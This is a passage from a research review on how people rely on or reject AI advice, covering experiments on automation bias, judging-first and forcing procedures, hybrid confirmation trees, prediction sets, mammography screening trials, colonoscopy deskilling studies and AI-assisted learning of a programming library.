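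Researchers checking other researchers' work may have a similar difficulty. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce published findings in quantitative social science and to find coding errors in them. Some worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal human oversight. Unaided and assisted teams reproduced about the same share of results (94% and 91%). But the unaided teams found significantly more major errors than the assisted teams, which found 0.4 more per team than the AI-led teams, as Brodeur and colleagues had reported in a working paper. This is unusually direct evidence, because the participants were scientists doing scientific work. The experiment doesn't show why the assisted teams found fewer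 errors than the unaided ones. They may have trusted ChatGPT's reading of the code, or spent time on prompts that the unaided teams spent on the code. The versions of ChatGPT they used are also well out of date.

The largest measured effect of wrong advice on professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from right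 ones. A real product that was wrong on three mammograms in ten would probably also lose its users' trust over time.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback from a poor model lowered accuracy by 4.3% among qualified radiographers and 9.6% among students. The feedback still helped both groups overall.

Whether people correct machine advice depends on effort as well as expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. If an interface lets users accept a label with one click but requires them to fill in a form to change it, they will therefore tend to agree with the suggestion, whatever their expertise.

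### Good advice that people reject

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Dislike of the machine is only one possible reason that access helped so little, since the physicians also had to decide what to ask the model, and a poor question can lead even a good model to give a less useful answer.

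People also discount advice from other people. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, though moving halfway would have been more accurate. A person who ignores a classifier may therefore be resistant to advice from any source. To isolate aversion to machines, experimenters have to give the same advice under two labels, "human" and "AI".

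Two recent experiments conflict on whether people are less willing to accept advice attributed to a machine. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students in computer science assessed recommendations taken from reports by the Dutch cyber-security centre, and disagreed with them more often when these were labelled as coming from AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from an "algorithm" or a "human analyst". The cadets changed their answers about equally often for both, but nearly twice as often when the experimenters had described the adviser as extensively tested.

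Kahn and colleagues also report an algorithm-aversion rate of 44% among cadets and 45% in a comparison group from the general public. These rates are probably poor measures of aversion. The number of trials used to calculate them (516 for the cadets) is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, and kept that answer when the system agreed, therefore seems to be counted as having rejected good advice.

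*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, found both aversion to AI and appreciation of it. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. They prefer humans when they think AI is less competent. Few scientific decisions call for personal treatment, so scientists' attitudes should depend mainly on how capable they think the system is. However, the studies measured only preferences, and either preference can be mistaken.

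### From lay participants to experts

Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay people or crowdworkers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly, and they lose nothing if they wrongly predict whether a stranger will reoffend. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this inflates automation bias. Four of the studies it covers found no such bias, and all four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Three others that gave experts familiar tasks found only weak evidence of it.

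The West Point experiment supports the same conclusion. When the advice was wrong and participants could have checked it against the picture, an estimated 8% of cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18% among university-educated people of the same age. These estimates adjust for practice scores and background in AI. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so three more years of public experience with AI may explain some of the gap. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' training helped, but knowing more about AI does not always help people judge their own work with it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with ChatGPT. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance and less accurate in judging it.

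Experts seem more likely than novices to discount good machine advice and less likely to follow bad advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research that found both tendencies. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions about teaching, while people with no tutoring experience followed the AI more readily. The novices accepted more of the AI's mistakes but were still more accurate overall, because it was usually right.

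*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) applies the same measures to non-experts judging art and to professionals in dermatology. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% in art and from 51% to 44% in dermatology.

| | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Art, non-experts | 31% | 67% |
| Dermatology, professionals | 10% | 85% |

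Part of this resistance was to advice in general, whether right or wrong. The people who did best when the advice about art was wrong did worse when it was right, though this link was weaker in dermatology.

Whether the dermatologists' caution or the non-experts' greater trust works better depends on the model. Suppose that, among cases in which either the person or the model is right but not both, the model is right in a share *q*. Someone with the dermatologists' habits then ends up right in 0.10*q* + 0.85(1 − *q*) of these cases, and someone with the non-experts' habits in 0.31*q* + 0.67(1 − *q*). The cautious habits are better while *q* is below about 46%. If the model is right in 80% of these cases, the cautious person gets 25% of them right, the more trusting person 38%, and someone who always follows the model 80%. The rates come from different tasks, and people might adjust to a better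 model, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect. It suggests that the scepticism that protected experts from weak systems' errors leads to more errors than greater trust would once a system outperforms them.

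## Experiments on procedures meant to keep expert judgement independent

Once an astronomer has seen a classifier's score, she can't know what she would have thought without it, and the observatory may lose an independent second opinion. Researchers have tested several ways to prevent this. Most control when the expert sees the model's answer or how much of it she sees.

### Judging before seeing the advice

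The simplest procedure is the two-step method described in the previous section, in which the astronomer records her own answer before she sees the system's score. The aim is to avoid *anchoring*, the tendency of a person's answer to shift towards the first one she sees.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. Nearly all the difference came from findings that did not need urgent care.

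Judging first protected the radiologists' independence, but they then made little use of the AI's advice. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those on which the AI disagreed with them. They took no longer than the other group (about 190 seconds per image on average) but rated the AI as less useful. The two groups were 90% and 91% accurate, while the AI was 94% accurate. Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported no findings would have scored 93%.

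Other experts moved much further from their first answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue moved, on average, about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, whether or not that improved the estimate. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who diagnosed first agreed with the AI more in the end than physicians who used it throughout did, though accuracy improved by similar amounts in both groups. But the first group had five specialists and the second had three specialists and three residents, so the difference in agreement may come from the people and not the procedure.

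The benefit of judging first also depends on whether the AI's advice is right. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony. When the AI was wrong, judgements made before seeing its assessment were more accurate than those made after. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment before judging improved accuracy in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second, larger one.

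Language models can also anchor on the person's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which is now an old model. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone scored 87%. The differences between the two orders in score and in time per case (688 seconds when the physician answered first, 631 when the AI did) could both be due to chance.

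Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen their answers. A physician could easily mistake this overlap for independent confirmation. The remedy is to have the model answer before it receives the physician's opinion.

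### Devices that force reflection

Judging first is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an answer. Medicine and aviation used forcing functions such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" before researchers applied them to AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the advice and an explanation at once, and some of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

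Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a substitute for it. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with a forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing devices cut over-reliance on wrong advice from 64% to 48%, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and they did not significantly improve accuracy over all meals. Judging from the averages, people using them did roughly five percentage points worse on the meals the AI got right, so some of the over-reliance seems to have turned into under-reliance. The three devices did not differ significantly, so making people commit to an answer had no clear advantage over making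 them wait.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that such procedures may mainly benefit people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, these people improved at the whole task, including the choice of substitute, while the others did not improve significantly. But both groups improved at spotting the right ingredient, so support for the warning depends on which result one considers.

More recent systems often show a plan before acting, and a person has to judge whether it makes sense. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another about what would happen if a key step changed, a third both kinds and a fourth neither. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without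 making the task more taxing. Asking both kinds didn't help further and may have done harm. In separate interviews, 12 users considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that relied on user feedback would probably have chosen the less effective questions.

Forcing devices do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that some devices may worsen automation bias, and mentions physicians' "alert fatigue". A physician who has already dismissed 50 prompts will probably not think hard about the next one.

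### The hybrid confirmation tree

In the procedures described so far, the person who receives the advice also decides whether to follow it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose giving that decision to someone else. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides the case without seeing either answer. Nobody has to work out when to trust the model, and unlike most deferral rules, the procedure needs no records of past performance.

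Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each astronomer is right 80% of the time, the classifier is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first astronomer and the classifier are both right on 680 candidates and both wrong on 30. They disagree on the other 290, and a second astronomer settles 232 of those correctly. The tree therefore gets 912 right and 88 wrong.

The table compares this arrangement with others. For the astronomer with advice, it uses average rates from Berger and colleagues' data, in which people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice 34% of the time, and people who were initially right kept their answer against wrong advice 80% of the time.

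| Arrangement | Errors, 85% classifier | Errors, 95% classifier | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Astronomer with advice | 166 | 143 | 1,000 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 88 | 56 | 1,290 or 1,230 |
| Two astronomers, with a third to settle disagreements | 104 | 104 | 2,320 |

With the 85% classifier, the tree makes fewer errors than the all-human arrangement with little more than half the work. An expert tie-breaker who was right 95% of the time would reduce the errors further, to about 45, and would have to look at only 290 candidates. Those errors would include the 30 candidates on which the first astronomer and the classifier make the same mistake, because nobody would look at them again.

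With the 95% classifier, the tree makes more errors than the classifier alone. The tree can overrule the classifier only when both astronomers disagree with it. If *p* is each astronomer's accuracy and *a* the classifier's, the tree corrects the classifier in a share (1 − *a*)*p*² of cases and spoils a right answer in a share *a*(1 − *p*)². It therefore beats the classifier only when

*a* / (1 − *a*) < (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

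For astronomers who are right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 16, so the limit is a classifier accuracy of about 94%. For astronomers who are right 90% of the time, the limit is nearly 99%.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten data sets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. It was more accurate than giving people the model's advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average, and needed a second person to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases. When the model was right and the first person wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the model 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted correct advice. But when the model was wrong and the first person right, the tie-breaker rejected the model's answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice.

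That 47% suggests that people and models often find the same cases difficult, which the worked example doesn't account for. The published averages imply that the tree was right in about 77% of cases, the same as the models alone. If mistakes had been independent, it would have been right in about 81%. The evidence therefore supports replacing advice with the tree, but it doesn't show that the tree is better on average than the model alone. The results also come from combining answers people had already given without advice. A tie-breaker who knows a case is disputed might judge it differently.

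### Showing a narrowed set of options

A system can also show the expert a short list of answers without revealing which one it ranks highest. A *prediction set* is a list built to contain the right answer with a chosen frequency, called its coverage. The usual method is *conformal prediction*. For 95% coverage, an observatory takes past candidates of known type and records the score the classifier gave each one's true type. It then finds the threshold that about 95% of those scores reached, with a small correction for the number of candidates. For a new candidate, it lists every type that scores at or above the threshold.

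A conformal prediction set may contain one option for a clear image and five for a blurred one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) contrasts this with always showing a fixed number of options, such as the top three, which doesn't let the user choose an error rate in advance. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that more certainty requires a longer list.

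In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022), the expert must choose from a set of answers that the system provides. The system therefore controls how much freedom she has, and she doesn't need to know when to trust it. Simulated experts consistently gave more correct answers with sets of varying size than with sets of fixed size. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), simulated experts were less accurate with some sets that had higher coverage. A larger set is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also contains more wrong ones.

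Like overall calibration, the 95% is an average that can hide failures on rare types. If the sets always omitted a rare kind of explosion, an astronomer who had to choose from them could never report it, even if she recognised it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) studied this problem in plant and animal identification. One adjusted scoring method raised simulated users' accuracy on the species they identified worst, with only a slight loss on those they identified best. Letting the expert answer "none of these" would be safer for research, but the procedure would then again depend on her knowing when to overrule the system.

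Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a series of linked decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They had 1,600 people play a game in which a fire spreads across a ten-by-ten grid of forest and the player puts out one burning square at each step. An AI agent scored each burning square from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only squares scoring within a set margin of the highest score. With a margin of 0.1 and squares scored 1.00, 0.94 and 0.70, the player would normally choose between the first two. The player's options range from almost no choice at a margin of 0 to every burning square at a margin of 1.

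With the best margin, about 0.1, players lost roughly 30% less forest than players without help and about 2.3% less than the agent playing alone. The agent was far better than unaided players, so this is a rare case in which people improved on a stronger machine. The gain over the agent is small, though, and Straitouri and colleagues seem to have chosen the best margin from the same games they used to measure the gain, which would slightly inflate it. They also call the game a toy, and its players were not firefighters.

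Developers are starting to apply prediction sets to research decisions. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) built sets with a target coverage of 95% for ten types of decision that AI agents make during scientific work. A model that used information about the project's state produced smaller sets than one given only the question, with similar coverage. A scientist checking the agent would have fewer alternatives to read, but this result doesn't show that she would catch more of its mistakes.

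### Explanations, confidence and corrections

Explanations leave the advice in place and are meant to help the expert judge it. They can reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than finding it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which they did so only under that condition. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. In both tasks a person can check a suggested answer directly, for example by adding up the lengths along a path. Partial explanations, meant to make people think, reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

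Many explanations of AI output in science leave the expert to judge whether the output is right. A heat map may show which pixels a classifier used, for example, but the astronomer still has to decide whether those pixels show an explosion. Raees and Papangelis note that studies have often found that explanations cause over-reliance, and *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy. In the skin-cancer data that Berger and colleagues analysed, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not make dermatologists more accurate. In a re-analysis described in an earlier section, explanations seemed to help only people who also learned whether the answers were right.

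Showing a confidence score has a similar weakness, because people may respond to how a system presents the number. The veterinary system showed its confidence for every finding and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, but 48% of those between 60% and 65%. Such a small difference in confidence can hardly justify that jump. Among radiologists who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%, so the triangle seems to have influenced them less.

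A simple warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments in a medical setting that warning people about AI errors and biases made them less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

Experts often want to correct a model as well as overrule it. Their corrections can improve the model, but making them may also change how experts see it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. The system's accuracy stayed the same throughout, but people who adjusted the boxes considered it less accurate, and trusted it less, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Whether they believed the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

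Correcting the system did not lower people's trust when they instead adjusted the list of words that best identified a text's topic, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. An astronomer who regularly fixes a classifier's clear mistakes may therefore come to underestimate it. That could keep her from relying too much on a weak system, but it would also make her reject more good advice from a strong one.

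### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Does it preserve independent information? | Does it work when the model is much more accurate? | Will busy experts keep using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Yes, if the system stores the first answer | Poorly if people rarely revise | Little or no extra time, but radiologists found the AI less useful |
| Other forcing devices | Only if people form a view before reading the advice | It reduces over-reliance but may add under-reliance | Doubtful, since people may prefer less effective devices |
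| Confirmation tree | Yes | No, above the limit set by human accuracy | It needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases |
| Narrowed options | Partly, since the model's favourite can stay hidden | Yes in the fire game, with a narrow margin | Less to consider, but untested on working experts |
| Explanations and confidence | No | Mainly where answers are easy to check | Easy to use, and easy to ignore |
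| Correcting the model | No | It may lower trust too far | Users often want to do it |

The last column is the least certain. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took 15 minutes on average and Everett and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour, but an observatory would need a procedure to last for years, and habits can change a great deal in that time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists using an AI system to detect blood clots in the lungs. The share of the system's positive findings that they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the system was reliable, or they may have started checking less carefully.

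*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals and found that ways of working with AI that preserved people's own understanding tended to reduce how much of the task they completed. A manager who evaluates reviewers by how many tasks they complete will therefore discourage the habits that keep their judgement independent.

When a model is much more accurate than its users, having them judge first may be more useful for measuring their judgement than for improving each decision. An observatory could hide the classifier's score on a random 50 of every 1,000 candidates until the astronomer had recorded her answer. Once the true types were known, the observatory could check whether she still caught the classifier's mistakes, and it would have the records that learning to defer requires. Even if judging first took 9% longer, as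 it did in Everett and colleagues' trial, doing it for one candidate in twenty would add less than 0.5% to her working time.

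## Trials in working practice and the loss of skill

Unlike an hour-long experiment, a trial in working practice can show what people do with a system after months of use, when they have a full caseload and a mistake can harm someone. Such trials are scarce. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, examined 405 papers on decision support for clinicians. Of these, 164 evaluated a particular algorithm, 70 of those did so under something like real working conditions, and only 31 of the 70 used new cases instead of old records. They had searched for such studies, so the true share is probably lower.

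Most of the trials come from medicine because hospitals and cancer registries record what later happened to each patient, whereas laboratories and engineering offices seldom follow up the options they turned down. Medical results transfer best to similar work, such as sorting telescope images or inspecting welds, in which trained people make one kind of judgement thousands of times and the correct answer eventually becomes known. Medical results are a weaker guide to choosing an experiment or approving a design.

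### Which scans need a second reader

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a model could decide which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

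In the AI group, the model gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The model also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The table adds detection and workload figures from the expert-panel position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

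| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last. The trial's main aim was to show that the new arrangement would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded, because the ratio of the rates in the two groups was 0.88 and its 95% interval, from 0.65 to 1.18, was entirely below 1.20. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the result as a 12% reduction,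 but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Applying the rates to the group sizes gives about 75 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Some may have been cancers that would later have become dangerous, and others may have been slow growths that never would have. Both kinds raise the share of cancers caught. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

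MASAI is a large randomised test of a model that allocates experts' attention. If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut from two readings per scan leaves about 1.12, so roughly one scan in eight had a second reader. Using the model's scores to assign readers reduced the workload. The extra cancers found may have come from the model's help with detection, but the trial tested both uses together and cannot separate their effects. A laboratory where two people already label every image could copy the arrangement, provided it had some equivalent of interval cancers to show what the readers missed.

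At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it did not test leaving any scans to the model alone. The study of model versions suggests that doing so could miss cancers. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the screen-detected cancers in that study's own data. About one in eight scored lower, and a programme in which radiologists read only the scans scoring 10 would have missed them. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5%, so an update can change which patients get a second reader even if the rule stays the same.

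A trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, addressed the question more directly. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, it included 31,301 women and compared standard double reading with a strategy in which no radiologist read the scans that the model classed as low-risk. Two radiologists read the rest with the model's support. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the model-based strategy cut workload by more than 60% and found over 15% more cancers, while recalls for further tests rose by around 14%. But the researchers applied both strategies to every woman, so radiologists still read the low-risk scans and no woman depended on the model alone. Cancers that both strategies missed would emerge only later.

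### Doctors working with the AI switched off

Neither screening trial measured whether radiologists' own ability changed. A colonoscopy study tried to measure this for endoscopists, the doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of their skill is the share of procedures in which they find at least one.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each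 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before the introduction, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure did not change, so the fall was in the less dangerous growths.

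The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists and perform 1,382 procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting. Patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The reason for the procedure was unknown for 37% of all patients. Detection also fell most in the two centres where it had been highest, as would happen if their earlier results were partly due to chance.

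The procedures done with AI in the second period make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, about three points more than without AI in the same period but three points less than without AI in the first period. Randomised trials had found that AI adds about eight points. If patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, that would explain why both later figures were low. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the unaided work of doctors in the trials' comparison groups may also have got worse.

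Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the system was off. Such a change of habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. In reply to letters about the study, the researchers said it generated a hypothesis for better trials to test.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

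| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the system was removed than it had at the start. The less experienced doctors did better only while they had the system, so they didn't measurably learn from it either.

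The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the system is removed. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they mostly ignored it, and if so they had little to unlearn. The less experienced ones were on average almost two years into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have masked a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer procedures in that phase. The trial's margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate decline in both groups.

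Another study, by a team led by Okumura that included developers of the AI system, followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), doctors who already detected many adenomas improved even without AI, while weaker ones did not change. Together, these studies make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely, but a smaller or temporary one remains possible.

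### Learning a programming library with an assistant

Someone who uses AI for a task from the start may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help, and it could write the full solution on request. The assistant was based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

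The assisted group finished in about 23 minutes and the unassisted group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, gives average quiz scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without the assistant made more errors and had to fix them by themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

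The assistant can save time, although some people saved none because they spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Four of the 26 unaided developers ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with the assistant finished it. In a pilot with 20 people, the assisted group was significantly faster but learned less.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted developers by how they had used it.

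| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
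| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows scored about 69% on average, roughly the same as developers without AI, and the 12 in the last three scored about 33%. The people who had the assistant fix their code were the slowest and learned the least, even though they had written some of it themselves. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or able to begin with. Telling others to copy them might not produce the same scores.

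Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show who would still understand the library a month later. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the trial is better evidence about professionals learning a new tool than about students entering a field. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents that need fewer questions from the user, because writing a question also makes people think.

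### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The colonoscopy studies tested whether experts lose a skill they already have, while the coding trial tested whether people gain a new one. These problems need different remedies. An expert has a record of earlier unaided work, so an employer can detect a decline and schedule practice to reverse it. The hidden-score checks described in the previous section would give an astronomer that practice and give the observatory the data to detect a decline.

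A newcomer has no such record. If a doctoral student has always had an assistant to write the analysis code, the finished code may look like the work of someone who understands it. A supervisor can tell the difference only by testing the student without the assistant, for example by planting an error in the code for the student to find. The coding trial suggests letting students attempt a new method and repair their own failures before delegating such work to a system, or restricting the assistant to explanations at first. Once students understand the method, delegating it does them less harm. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

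Evidence from longer periods is weaker. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a ten-week experiment in which 32 undergraduates learned a web-programming tool. Those who relied more on AI acquired less skill, but this may be because weaker students used AI more often. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, most participants said they learned less deeply with AI. In 12 of 13 interviews, they asked senior colleagues only about project conventions, business rules and system design, and no longer about how to write code. A junior scientist who stops asking a colleague why a measurement failed may also miss the unwritten knowledge that comes with the answer.

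Newcomers may also get fewer chances to learn because employers hire fewer of them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites payroll data in which employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% after late 2022, while the same firms employed 6% to 12% more older developers. These figures don't establish that AI was the cause. If it was, firms are saving money by employing fewer of the people who would become their senior staff. Research groups face a similar choice when an agent can do the routine analysis they used to give a first-year student.

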